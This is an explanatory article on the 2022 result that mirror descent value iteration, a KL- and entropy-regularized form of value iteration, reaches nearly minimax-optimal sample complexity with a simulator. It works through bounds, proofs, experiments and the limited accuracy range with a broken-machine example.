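# Kozuno, Geist and co-authors on the minimax optimality of KL- and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning

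## How many simulator samples a good policy needs

In reinforcement learning, a program uses rewards to learn a policy, or way of acting. Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* that a simple algorithm, mirror descent value iteration (MDVI), finds a near-optimal policy with nearly as few simulator samples as any algorithm could. The guarantee applies when the required accuracy is fine enough.

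The first of the paper's thirteen authors is Tadashi Kozuno of the University of Alberta, and the last is Csaba Szepesvári of Alberta and DeepMind. Two of the others, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and Rémi Munos, had worked out the lower bound that the new theorem nearly matches ten years earlier. Matthieu Geist was at Google Research's Brain team when the paper appeared. He later worked at Cohere, a language-model company, and is now a principal scientist at the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that applies machine learning to animal communication, according to its profile *Matthieu Geist*.

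### A machine that breaks down

An example is a machine that is either working or permanently broken. It earns a reward of 1 each day it works and nothing once it breaks. Its operator can run it fast or gently. A working machine keeps working the next day with probability 0.90 if run fast and 0.91 if run gently.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state-action pair, a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. With X states and A actions, there are XA state-action pairs, or four in this example. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, such as "always run it gently" or "toss a coin every morning to decide."

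Comparing policies requires adding up rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. If γ = 0.9, a machine that never broke would have a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This maximum, 1/(1−γ), is the effective horizon H, roughly the number of steps ahead at which rewards still matter. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each starting state. If the machine survives each day with probability q, its value v satisfies v = 1 + γqv, so v = 1/(1−γq). This gives 5.26 for running the machine fast and 5.52 for running it gently.

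A policy is ε-optimal if its value falls short of the best possible by at most ε from every state. The policy of running the machine fast falls short by 0.26, so it is 0.3-optimal but not 0.1-optimal.

All this assumes that the operator knows the survival probabilities. The learner in the 2022 paper knows the rewards but not the probabilities. It can query a generative model, which is a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a random next state. The term is unrelated to generative AI. The learner can query any state-action pair as often as it likes, including pairs it would hardly ever reach by acting. This removes the problem of exploration, so the remaining question is how many queries the learner needs to find a good policy.

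### Value iteration, entropy and KL divergence

When the probabilities are known, the textbook way to find the best policy is value iteration. It starts from any guess of the value function, say zero everywhere, and repeats the update

$$v_{k+1}(x) = \max_a \Big[\, r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_y P(y \mid x,a)\, v_k(y) \Big]$$

where r(x,a) is the reward for action a in state x and P(y | x,a) is the chance that state y follows. For the working machine the guesses run 1, 1.82, 2.49 and so on up to 5.52. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least a factor γ, so the number of passes grows in proportion to H. The quantity in square brackets is the Q-value of the pair: what action a is worth now if everything afterwards goes as v<sub>k</sub> predicts. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state. A learner with only a simulator replaces the sum over y by an average over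 sampled next states, and that is where the sampling error gets in.

MDVI adds two terms to this update, both of them measures on probability distributions. Entropy, −Σ p(a) log p(a), measures how spread out a distribution p is. A policy that tosses a fair coin between two actions has entropy 0.69 (with natural logarithms), one that picks the first action nine times in ten has 0.33, and one that never varies has zero. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how far one distribution p is from another, q:

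$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. It is only loosely a distance, because it isn't symmetric. From a policy that picks one of two actions nine times in ten to a policy that picks each equally often, it is 0.37, and in the other direction it is 0.51. MDVI penalizes each new policy for its KL divergence from the previous iteration's policy and adds a bonus for entropy.

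### The H³ floor

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, whose journal version followed in 2013, established the limit that theorists have since used to judge algorithms. Before their work, the best lower bound grew as H² and the best upper bound as H⁴. They showed that both are of order XA·H³/ε², up to a logarithm, for estimating every optimal Q-value to within ε. Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process*, extended the lower bound to finding a near-optimal policy. Given such a policy, one can estimate its values with about X·H³/ε² further samples, a small addition when there are many actions. If a method could find the policy with far fewer than XA·H³/ε² samples, it could therefore also be used to estimate the values with fewer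 samples than the earlier bound allows.

The power of three looks arbitrary until one works through a case. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, use a hard problem that is essentially a room full of the machines above. Each working state pays 1 and survives a step with probability close to γ, so a typical machine lasts about H steps. In one state, one planted action survives slightly more often, and the learner has to find it. Near q = γ the formula v = 1/(1−γq) is steep: a change of Δ in the survival probability moves the value by about H²Δ/4. Getting within ε of the best value therefore means detecting differences in survival of order ε/H². Breakdowns are rare, about one query in H, so a single observation has a variance of about 1/H. The number of observations needed to detect a difference is the variance divided by the square of the difference:

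$$\frac{1/H}{(\varepsilon/H^2)^2} = \frac{H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The planted action could be at almost any of the XA state-action pairs, so the learner has to check them all, which gives the factor XA.

The proof does this bookkeeping with the KL divergence, here between the outcomes of a query under two rival hypotheses. For survival probabilities of 0.90 and 0.91 it comes to about 0.0006 per query, so the operator would need something like 1,700 queries to tell the two apart with any confidence. (This use of KL has no connection with the penalty in the algorithm. The same formula happens to serve both.)

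Zurek and Chen point out gaps in the proof by Azar and colleagues. One step assumes that an estimate of a pair's Q-value can ignore samples from other pairs, but in the hard problems several pairs share a hidden parameter, so samples from one carry information about another. Another step treats errors at different pairs as independent given the sample counts, which can fail when a learner chooses its queries based on earlier answers. The H³ bound still holds. Zurek and Chen give a new proof for learners that fix in advance how many samples to draw from each pair, as MDVI does, and for learners that adapt they cite an H³ bound by Feng and co-authors from 2020.

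An algorithm is minimax optimal if, on the hardest problem of a given size, it needs no more samples than the lower bound for any algorithm. "Nearly" minimax optimal allows extra logarithmic factors. Many MDPs are far easier than this worst case, and the bound is little help in predicting which algorithm will do best on them.

Still, an extra factor of H can make the number of samples impractical. With H = 100 (γ = 0.99), 1,000 state-action pairs and a target of ε = 0.1, XA·H³/ε² is 100 billion samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. A simulator that produces a million samples a second would take 28 hours to generate them. With H⁴ in place of H³, it would take 116 days, and with H⁵, about 32 years.

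### What earlier methods needed

The obvious approach is to build a model of the MDP by querying every state-action pair equally often and treating the observed frequencies of next states as the true probabilities, then solve that model. Azar and colleagues showed that the number of samples this needs for accurate Q-values scales as H³. Guaranteeing a good policy is harder, because a greedy policy built on Q-values that are off by ε can itself be off by as much as Hε. Making the Q-values H times more accurate compensates for this, but it multiplies the samples by H², which raises the scaling to H⁵. Their 2013 analysis avoided this increase only for very small ε.

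In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019) showed that the loss came from the analysis rather than the method. Any planner that solves the estimated MDP accurately enough returns an ε-optimal policy from about XA·H³/ε² samples. This holds even when there are far fewer samples than the X²A entries of the transition table, so that the estimated model is mostly wrong in detail. Zurek and Chen have since tightened the logarithmic factor, and their upper and lower bounds now match up to a constant for learners with a fixed sampling plan.

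So the question of how many samples are needed was nearly settled before 2022. But model-based methods require more computation than model-free ones, according to Kozuno and colleagues. A model-free method keeps a running estimate for each state-action pair and updates it as samples arrive, without building a transition table.

Q-learning is the best-known example. For each sampled next state, it moves the stored Q-value a small step towards the reward plus γ times the highest stored Q-value at that next state. One early bound on the number of samples it needs, for step sizes of 1/t, grew exponentially in H, and better step sizes had reduced the bound to H⁵ by 2019. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) lowered it to XA·H⁴/ε². The paper also proved that this bound cannot be improved, except by logarithmic factors, by constructing an MDP with four states and two actions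 on which Q-learning needs that many iterations.

Q-learning's extra factor of H comes from the maximum in its update. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 5 and each estimate is off by 0.1, up or down with equal chance. The larger of the two estimates then averages 5.05. Q-learning uses that overestimate in the next update, and the bias builds up along the horizon. With only one action there is no maximum to take, and Li and colleagues show that the same algorithm then achieves H³. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both still put plain Q-learning one factor of H above the optimum.

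Model-free methods reached H³ before 2022 through variance reduction. The learner first uses a large batch of samples to estimate the expected next-step value under a fixed reference guess of the value function. In later passes it estimates only how far that expectation has shifted from the reference. The shift is small, so a few samples are enough.

To halve an error of u in the current guess, ordinary sampled value iteration needs about H passes with about H⁴/u² samples per pair in each, or about H⁵/u² in total. With a reference guess, the learner needs H⁴/u² samples per pair once and only about H² in each later pass. Sidford and colleagues removed one more factor of H by bounding more tightly how errors accumulate over time, which gave the first model-free method to find ε-optimal policies at the H³ rate. Wainwright's *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (2019) obtained the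 same rate for Q-values with a modified form of Q-learning.

Variance reduction makes the algorithm more complicated. As the guess improves, the reference becomes outdated, so the learner has to adopt the improved guess as its new reference, draw another large batch of samples and start again. Each round is called an epoch, and in Sidford and colleagues' method an epoch halves the error. To get a good policy as well as good values, they also lower every estimate by its likely error, so that the stored values never overstate what the current policy earns. Kozuno and colleagues object to this pessimism on practical grounds, because a learner without a simulator has to explore, and the standard way to make it explore is to overrate what it hasn't tried. Variance reduction is still used. In *Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning*, Boveiri and Mohajerin Esfahani (2024) combine it with a second scheme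 of their own to get a minimax-optimal method for Q-values.

Kozuno and colleagues acknowledge that, before their 2022 paper, averaging the successive Q-functions from Q-learning had already reached H³ without variance reduction, but only for Q-values. Turning those into a good policy takes more data and computation. There was still no simple model-free method that found a near-optimal policy at the H³ rate. MDVI is such a method, and it repeats a single update with fresh samples each time, with no epochs and no reference guess to refresh.

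## Running mirror descent value iteration

MDVI runs the same loop as value iteration but changes the step that takes the maximum. At iteration k the learner holds a table of Q-value estimates, q<sub>k</sub>, and the policy from the iteration before, π<sub>k−1</sub>. In each state x the new policy π<sub>k</sub> is the distribution p over actions that maximizes

$$\sum_a p(a)\Big[\,q_k(x,a)-\tau\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi_{k-1}(a\mid x)}-\kappa\log p(a)\Big]$$

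The first term is the expected Q-value, the second is the KL penalty, with weight τ, and the third is the entropy bonus, with weight κ. The maximum, including the KL and entropy terms, becomes the value estimate v<sub>k</sub>(x). The learner then draws M next states for every state-action pair and sets q<sub>k+1</sub>(x,a) to the reward plus γ times the average of v<sub>k</sub> over those M states.

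### The hidden average

This maximization has an exact solution. Collecting the terms that contain log p(a), dividing everything by τ+κ and writing α for τ/(τ+κ) turns the objective into

$$\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{\pi_{k-1}(a\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\exp\!\big(q_k(x,a)/(\tau+\kappa)\big)}{p(a)}$$

Up to a constant, this is minus the KL divergence from p to the distribution proportional to the numerator. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so

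$$\pi_k(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}(a\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\exp\!\big(q_k(x,a)/(\tau+\kappa)\big)$$

For example, if τ = κ = 0.5, then α = 0.5. If the previous policy chose two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and their Q-values are now 5 and 6, the new probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. A greedy policy would choose the second action with probability 1.

The previous policy came from the same formula, and so did the one before it. Substituting them one after another, back to a uniform starting policy, gives

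$$\pi_k(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{s_k(x,a)}{\tau+\kappa}\Big),\qquad s_k=q_k+\alpha q_{k-1}+\alpha^2q_{k-2}+\dots+\alpha^{k-1}q_1$$

The normalizing constants are the same for every action in a state, so they drop out. The policy is then a softmax of a weighted sum of every Q-estimate so far, so each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its weighted sum. The KL penalty produces this averaging implicitly, because the previous policy depends on all the earlier estimates. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) identified the averaging as one reason KL penalties help, and the 2022 theorem builds on that finding.

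The machine from the previous section shows why averaging Q-estimates helps. Running it gently is worth 5.52, and running it fast for one day, then gently, is worth 5.48. Suppose the learner already has the right value for a working machine and draws one next state per action in each iteration. Each Q-estimate is then either 5.97 or 1, depending on whether the simulated machine survived. The two actions get the same outcome in 83% of iterations. Only the gently run machine survives in 9.1%, and only the fast one in 8.1%. A policy that is greedy on the latest estimates is therefore hardly better than choosing at random, and more iterations don't improve it. If the learner instead averages about 1,700 samples per action, the standard error of the estimated difference falls to the size of the true difference, and the learner can begin to tell the actions apart.

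In a table, s<sub>k</sub> is very easy to maintain, since s<sub>k</sub> = q<sub>k</sub> + αs<sub>k−1</sub>. This is harder with neural networks, because a sum of networks isn't a network of the same size. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) stores the last several Q-networks and computes their weighted sum explicitly. On MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari-style games, a longer memory improved performance up to a threshold, beyond which the results were close to those from keeping every network. Dropping the old networks does little harm because their weights in the sum are tiny.

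### Algorithm 1

Putting the solution back into the objective also gives a short formula for the value estimate:

$$v_k=w_k-\alpha w_{k-1},\qquad w_k(x)=(\tau+\kappa)\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{s_k(x,a)}{\tau+\kappa}\Big)$$

Kozuno and colleagues then let τ and κ shrink to zero while holding α fixed. The log-sum-exp becomes an ordinary maximum, the softmax becomes a greedy choice, and only the ratio α survives. What remains is their Algorithm 1, with inputs α, K (the number of iterations) and M (the number of next-state samples per pair in each iteration):

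1. Set s<sub>0</sub> to zero for every pair, and w<sub>0</sub> and w<sub>−1</sub> to zero for every state.
2. For k = 0, 1, …, K−1, compute v<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k</sub> − αw<sub>k−1</sub>.
3. For every pair (x,a), draw M fresh next states from the simulator and set q<sub>k+1</sub>(x,a) = r(x,a) + γ × (the average of v<sub>k</sub> over those states).
4. Update the running sum, s<sub>k+1</sub> = q<sub>k+1</sub> + αs<sub>k</sub>.
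5. Set w<sub>k+1</sub>(x) to the largest s<sub>k+1</sub>(x,a) over the actions, and return to step 2.
6. At the end, return the policies π<sub>0</sub>, …, π<sub>K</sub>, where π<sub>k</sub> picks the action with the highest s<sub>k</sub> in each state.

For the machine, with α = 0.9 and exact averages in place of samples, the first pass gives q<sub>1</sub> = 1 for both actions of the working state, so v<sub>1</sub> = 1. The first batch of samples is wasted because v<sub>0</sub> is zero everywhere. The second pass gives running sums of 2.71 for fast and 2.719 for gentle, so v<sub>2</sub> = 2.719 − 0.9 = 1.819. The first three values, 1, 1.82 and 2.49, match those of plain value iteration. As long as the greedy action stays the same, subtracting αw<sub>k−1</sub> removes the old estimates from the value exactly, so averaging steadies the choice of action without making the value lag.

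The weights in the sum s add up to 1/(1−α), so with α = 0.9, s settles near ten times the Q-values, while v gives the value estimates. Storing s takes one more table of size XA than Q-learning needs, but the time per iteration is the same.

The subtraction also reduces the overestimate that slows Q-learning. In the earlier example, with two actions both worth 5, the larger estimate averaged 5.05. In the same situation, if the errors are independent across iterations, v<sub>k</sub> settles at an average of about 5.013 with α = 0.9 and 5.004 with α = 0.99.

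### Small penalties instead of zero

The policies in Algorithm 1 are deterministic and have no entropy at all, which is odd for a method named after entropy regularization. The limit mainly simplifies the proof. Remark 1 of the paper covers penalties that are small but not zero. The log-sum-exp exceeds the true maximum by at most (τ+κ) log A, which is 0.007 for two actions and τ+κ = 0.01. In the error bounds this quantity appears multiplied by a constant that depends on H, so MDVI stays nearly minimax optimal if the penalties are small enough. (The formula printed in the remark omits the factor 1/(τ+κ) inside the exponential.)

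The remark doesn't specify how small the weight must be. Vieillard and co-authors cite a bound showing that the policy that is best with the entropy bonus falls short of the true optimum by at most κH log A. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) uses the same kind of bound to choose the weight. To approximate the unregularized optimum to within ε, the weight should be about ε/(H log A), and the number of samples needed is then again of order XA·H³/ε². For H = 10, two actions and ε = 0.1, the weight would be about 0.014.

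In *Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2023) tested Munchausen DQN, a deep-learning version of MDVI. In a gridworld they set κ = 0.00001 and τ = κγ/(1−γ), which makes α equal to γ. On MinAtar they used κ = 0.003 and τ = 0.027, so α = 0.9. When they set both penalties to zero in the gridworld, the method ended further from the optimum. Setting both to zero outright also removes the average and leaves ordinary value iteration, which differs from the limit in Algorithm 1.

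### Choosing α

After rescaling, a weighted sum with ratio α is as noisy as a plain average of (1+α)/(1−α) estimates, which is 19 estimates for α = 0.9 and 199 for α = 0.99. Raising τ relative to κ moves α towards 1 and averages away more of the sampling noise.

With no entropy bonus, α is 1 and every past estimate keeps its full weight. The noise then averages out completely, but the bad early estimates lose their influence so slowly that the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/K. A positive κ keeps α below 1, so old estimates fade, and for α between γ and 1 the error from the starting point shrinks like α<sup>K</sup>. Kozuno and co-authors estimate that the algorithm needs about H²/ε iterations for α = 1 and about 1/(1−α), up to a logarithm, for α below 1. With H = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is 100,000 iterations for α = 1 and a few hundred for α = 0.9.

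Running fewer iterations doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of samples, because averaging over fewer iterations requires more samples in each one (a larger M). But for a fixed total, using fewer iterations with more samples each makes the individual value estimates less noisy, which widens the range of ε for which the guarantee holds. Entropy regularization is therefore useful here because it speeds up the algorithm and widens this range. Entropy bonuses are usually justified by exploration, but exploration isn't needed when a simulator can be queried at any state and action.

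The 2022 paper states without proof that α = 1 is also nearly minimax optimal, for ε up to 1/H². Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, give a guarantee for this version, which they use as one component of a method for constrained problems. This component returns the last policy and uses K of order H²/ε and M of order H/ε.

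### The two theorems

Theorem 1 sets α = γ, so that the average covers roughly the last H estimates. For any ε up to 1/√H, it takes

$$K=\Big\lceil\frac{3}{1-\alpha}\log\frac{c_1H}{\varepsilon}+2\Big\rceil,\qquad M=\Big\lceil\frac{c_2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{16KXA}{\delta}\Big\rceil$$

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are constants of at least 1 that do not depend on the problem. The result is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − 3δ/4. It is, however, a non-stationary policy, one that changes with time. Its first action comes from π<sub>K</sub>, its second from π<sub>K−1</sub>, and so on back to π<sub>0</sub>, which it follows from then on. The order mirrors the way the algorithm built its values, where each estimate looks one step ahead using the estimate before it. The learner has to store every iterate, which the paper counts as KXA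 numbers.

Theorem 2 needs only the last policy, π<sub>K</sub>, used at every step. The price is a longer average, with α = 1−(1−γ)², and a narrower range, ε up to 1/H. The settings are

$$K=\Big\lceil\frac{5}{1-\alpha}\log\frac{c_3H}{\varepsilon}+2\Big\rceil,\qquad M=\Big\lceil\frac{c_4H}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{16KXA}{\delta}\Big\rceil$$

and the policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. Since 1/(1−α) is now H², this means about H times more iterations with about H times fewer samples in each. Multiplying K, M and XA gives order XA·H³/ε² in both theorems, up to logarithms.

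### A sample budget

Neither theorem gives values for its constants, so nobody can run the exact settings. Setting all of them to 1 at least shows the scale. Take γ = 0.9 (so H = 10), 16 state-action pairs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Iterations K | 141 | 2,305 |
| Samples per pair and iteration M | about 134,900 | about 16,300 |
| Total samples, K × M × 16 | about 304 million | about 600 million |
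| Policy to use | all iterates, newest first | the last one |

The headline expression H³XA/ε² is only 1.6 million. Theorem 1's total is 190 times larger, mostly because of logarithms, with K equal to 14.1 times H and M equal to 13.5 times H²/ε². The word "nearly" in "nearly minimax optimal" allows for this factor. The true constants are at least 1, so the two budgets are the smallest that the theorems could give. For this problem, which has 16 table entries, a simulator that produces a million samples a second would take five minutes to generate the first budget and ten to generate the second.

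### What happened on random problems

Kozuno and co-authors also compared MDVI with Q-learning on Garnets, a standard family of randomly generated MDPs. Each had 8 states, 2 actions and a branching factor of 2, so each state-action pair leads to one of two randomly chosen states, with randomly drawn probabilities. Each state has a reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They used γ = 0.9, so the problems are the same size as the one in the budget above. Over 100 MDPs, they counted the samples each method needed to reach a given ε. The gap widened as ε shrank, and at ε = 10⁻³ MDVI needed up to ten times fewer samples.

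H is also ten in these runs, and the theory puts a factor of H between the two methods: Q-learning's dependence on the horizon is H⁴, a result from Li and colleagues, and MDVI's is H³. (The paper's section on experiments mistakenly calls these "quadratic" and "cubic", which would make Q-learning the better method.) The match is suggestive at most. All the runs used one value of γ, so they can't show how the gap grows with the horizon, and random MDPs are not the worst cases that the exponents describe.

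The runs also didn't use the settings of either theorem. MDVI ran with α = 1 and M = 1, so it had no entropy term and drew one sample per state-action pair in each iteration. Even the guarantee for α = 1 requires M of order H/ε, which is 10,000 at ε = 10⁻³.

The Q-learning baseline was weak. It used a step size of 1/t, for which the early bound grew exponentially in H. In an appendix, the authors also tried a step size that shrinks more slowly, t<sup>−0.7</sup>. With this change, Q-learning matched MDVI at coarse accuracy, but MDVI remained far ahead at fine accuracy. MDVI got below an error of 10⁻³ within 100,000 iterations, and neither version of Q-learning did.

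Those 100,000 iterations used 1.6 million samples over the 16 pairs. So even the slower method reached ε = 10⁻³ with about half a percent of the samples that Theorem 1 prescribes for ε = 0.1. The theorems are a poor guide to how many samples an ordinary problem needs.

The way a run fails can reveal a poor choice of α or M. When α is below 1 and M is small, the error falls at first and then levels off above zero. In the machine example, α = 0.9 with M = 1 never averages more than the equivalent of 19 samples, however long it runs, when about 1,700 are needed. Increasing α or M fixes this. In the Garnet runs with M = 1, only values of α close to 1 came near the optimal policy, and only α = 1 kept improving towards it.

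Too large an M slows early progress because the learner uses its samples to refine value estimates that are still far from right. With α = 0.99, Theorem 2's choice for γ = 0.9, raising M lowered the level at which the error settled, but going from 5 samples to 10 slowed the start with no noticeable gain in final accuracy. The corresponding entry in the budget above is 16,300.

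## Checking the proof and the range where it holds

The proof of the two theorems builds on two earlier papers from overlapping groups of authors.

*A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) analyzed a broad family of penalties that includes the KL divergence. Vieillard and colleagues sum up the finding as "no harm", meaning that the penalty neither slows the method's convergence nor makes errors more damaging. The analysis did not show any benefit from the penalty.

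### Averaging errors instead of their sizes

Vieillard and colleagues found the benefit in 2020. Write e<sub>j</sub> for the error at iteration j, meaning the gap between the sampled update and the exact one, and ‖e<sub>j</sub>‖ for its largest size over all state-action pairs. With rewards of at most 1, the Q-values of the k-th policy fall short of the optimum by at most

$$\begin{aligned}\text{plain value iteration:}\quad & 2\gamma H^2\cdot\frac1H\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma^{k-j}\lVert e_j\rVert \;+\; 2H^2\gamma^k\\[4pt] \text{with previous-policy KL:}\quad & 2H\,\Big\lVert\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}e_j\Big\rVert \;+\; \frac{4H^2(1+\tau\log A)}{k}\end{aligned}$$

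The KL bound uses the size of the average error instead of the average size used in the bound for plain value iteration, so positive and negative errors can cancel. If the error alternates between +1 and −1, its average size is 1 but its average is about zero. The KL bound also has a factor of H in front instead of H². However, the last term, which comes from the starting guess, shrinks more slowly with the KL penalty. With H = 10 and a tiny τ, it takes 4,000 iterations to fall below 0.1, compared with 73 for plain value iteration.

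A rough conversion into samples shows how much this matters. An average over M samples has an error of about H/√M. For a near-optimal policy, the plain bound then asks for about H⁷/ε² samples per pair in total, and the KL bound for about H⁴/ε². (Vieillard and colleagues had noted the H⁴ rate, without proof, for Speedy Q-learning, a 2011 algorithm equivalent to a special case of MDVI with no entropy bonus.)

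With an entropy bonus, the plain average becomes the moving average of the previous section. If the errors are independent and equally noisy, the fraction of their variance that remains is the sum of the squared weights, (1−α)/(1+α), which is 5.3% for α = 0.9 and 0.5% for α = 0.99. This fraction never reaches zero. The 2020 bound for the two penalties together also has H² in front again, so the 2022 proof had to remove the extra factor of H before it could improve on H⁴.

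### The proof of Theorem 1

The proof by Kozuno and colleagues starts from the running sum s<sub>k</sub>. Let E<sub>k</sub> = e<sub>k</sub> + αe<sub>k−1</sub> + α²e<sub>k−2</sub> + … be the errors, added up with the same weights as the Q-estimates. Since v<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k</sub> − αw<sub>k−1</sub>, nearly everything cancels when the values are summed with these weights, which leaves

$$s_k=A_k\,r+\gamma P w_{k-1}+E_k,\qquad A_k=1+\alpha+\dots+\alpha^{k-1}$$

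where P averages over next states. This is the ordinary value-iteration update on a larger scale, with a single accumulated error. By induction, w<sub>k</sub> can't be far below A<sub>k</sub> times the optimal value. It also can't be far above A<sub>k</sub> times the value of the non-stationary policy π′, which uses the iterates newest first. Those two facts squeeze the policy's value against the optimum. For α = γ the result, Lemma 1, implies

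$$v^*-v^{\pi'}\le\frac1H\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\gamma^j\Big(\mathbb E_{*}\big|E_{K-j}(x_j,a_j)\big|+\mathbb E_{\pi'}\big|E_{K-j}(x_j,a_j)\big|\Big)+2(H+K)\gamma^K$$

Here (x<sub>j</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>) is the pair that the optimal policy, or π′, reaches after j steps. The last term is what remains of the starting guess. With the sample budget from the previous section (H = 10, K = 141), it is about 0.0001, a thousandth of the target ε.

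The non-stationary policy recovers the factor of H because it uses each iterate for a single step, so each accumulated error counts once. A policy that kept using the last iterate could incur the same error at every step.

Next the proof needs a bound on E<sub>k</sub>. Every v<sub>k</sub> lies between −H and H, so one sampled value can be off by at most 2H. Because each batch of samples is fresh, its error averages zero whatever the learner has computed so far. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality covers sums of exactly this kind, and it bounds E<sub>k</sub> by about H√(H/M). Adding this up over roughly H steps, with M = H²/ε² and without logarithms and constants, gives

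$$\frac1H\cdot\sqrt{\frac HM}\cdot H^2=\sqrt H\,\varepsilon$$

With H = 100, this is ten times too large. Multiplying M by H would fix it, but the total would then scale as H⁴, which is no better than Q-learning. The authors found no other settings that seemed to make this version of the argument work.

The crude bound is loose because its factor H² comes from assuming that the next state's value is as uncertain as possible at every step. Bernstein's inequality replaces this worst case with the actual standard deviation σ of the next state's value, plus a small correction. However, the noise in the samples depends on v<sub>k</sub>, which is itself random, rather than on the optimal value v*. The crude bound helps show that v<sub>k</sub> is close enough to v* for the two standard deviations to be similar.

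The remaining step is the total-variance technique, which Azar and colleagues used in their earlier work on the H³ rate. The machine from the first section shows why it works. A breakdown is costly, but the machine can break down only once, and after that nothing about its future is uncertain. In general, the variance Σ² of the whole discounted return satisfies

$$\Sigma_k^2=\gamma^2\sigma_k^2+\gamma^2P^{\pi_{k-1}}\Sigma_{k-1}^2$$

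so the variances of the single steps add up to the variance of the return. The return lies between −H and H, so its variance is at most H². If every step had a standard deviation of H, the variances would add up to far more than that. Jensen's inequality then bounds the discounted sum of the standard deviations by √(2H³). For the gently run machine, with H = 10, the sum is 8.7, while √(2H³) is 44.7 and H² is 100. The same arithmetic as before now gives

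$$\frac1H\cdot\sqrt{\frac HM}\cdot\sqrt{2H^3}=\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$$

and a larger constant in M absorbs the √2. Kozuno and colleagues had to extend the technique to policies that change over time, because half of the errors in Lemma 1 lie along the path of π′. The odd-looking success probability of 1 − 3δ/4 comes from three concentration bounds, each of which fails with probability at most δ/4.

Theorem 2 uses a fourth bound of this kind, hence its 1 − δ. Its proof follows the same route, but a learner that uses only the last policy faces an additional source of error, which is the change in the running sum between one iteration and the next. The longer average, with weights that add up to H² instead of H, makes this change small relative to the sum. The crude bound is again √H·ε, and the total-variance technique again removes the √H. (Lemma 27, which bounds the change between iterations,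 is off by a factor of 1/γ as printed: with a reward of 1 it already fails at the first iteration. The next step multiplies by γ, so the bound that depends on the lemma is still correct.)

### The limit on ε

The main weakness, which the authors concede, is that H³/ε² holds only for small ε. The limits on ε for the two theorems and for the version without an entropy bonus all come from the requirement that M be at least about H³. The proof allows each value estimate v<sub>k</sub> a sampling error of about H²/√M, which carries over to the standard deviation. This error can't be much larger than √H if √(2H³) is to remain the dominant term, so M has to be at least about H³. Theorem 1 sets M to about H²/ε², which reaches H³ when ε = 1/√H. Theorem 2 sets M to about H/ε², so its limit is ε = 1/H. Without the entropy bonus, M is about H/ε and the limit is ε = 1/H². Fewer iterations with larger batches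 therefore widen the range.

Other methods reach the H³ rate at much coarser accuracy. Sidford and colleagues' variance-reduced method reaches it for ε up to 1, and Agarwal and colleagues' model-based analysis for ε up to √H. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extends the range to H, which covers practically every useful accuracy target. The last column below gives H³/ε² at the edge of each range, which is the smallest number of samples per pair at which the optimal rate applies, ignoring constants and logarithms.

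| Method | Largest ε | With H = 100 | Samples per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wei and colleagues | H | 100 | 100 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | √H | 10 | 10,000 |
| Sidford and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 million |
| MDVI, Theorem 1 | 1/√H | 0.1 | 100 million |
| MDVI, Theorem 2 | 1/H | 0.01 | 10 billion |
| MDVI, no entropy bonus | 1/H² | 0.0001 | 100 trillion |

Kozuno and colleagues rank their own range second worst among the methods they compare. The original range of Azar and colleagues, √(H/X), shrinks as the number of states X grows. For H = 100, it is narrower than the range in Theorem 1 when X exceeds 10,000.

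With H = 100, values can be as high as 100, so Theorem 1 applies only when the target error ε is at most 0.1% of that maximum. For larger ε, up to √H, the crude bound still gives a weaker guarantee of H⁴/ε² samples per state-action pair. At ε = 1, that is 100 million samples, compared with 1 million for Sidford and colleagues.

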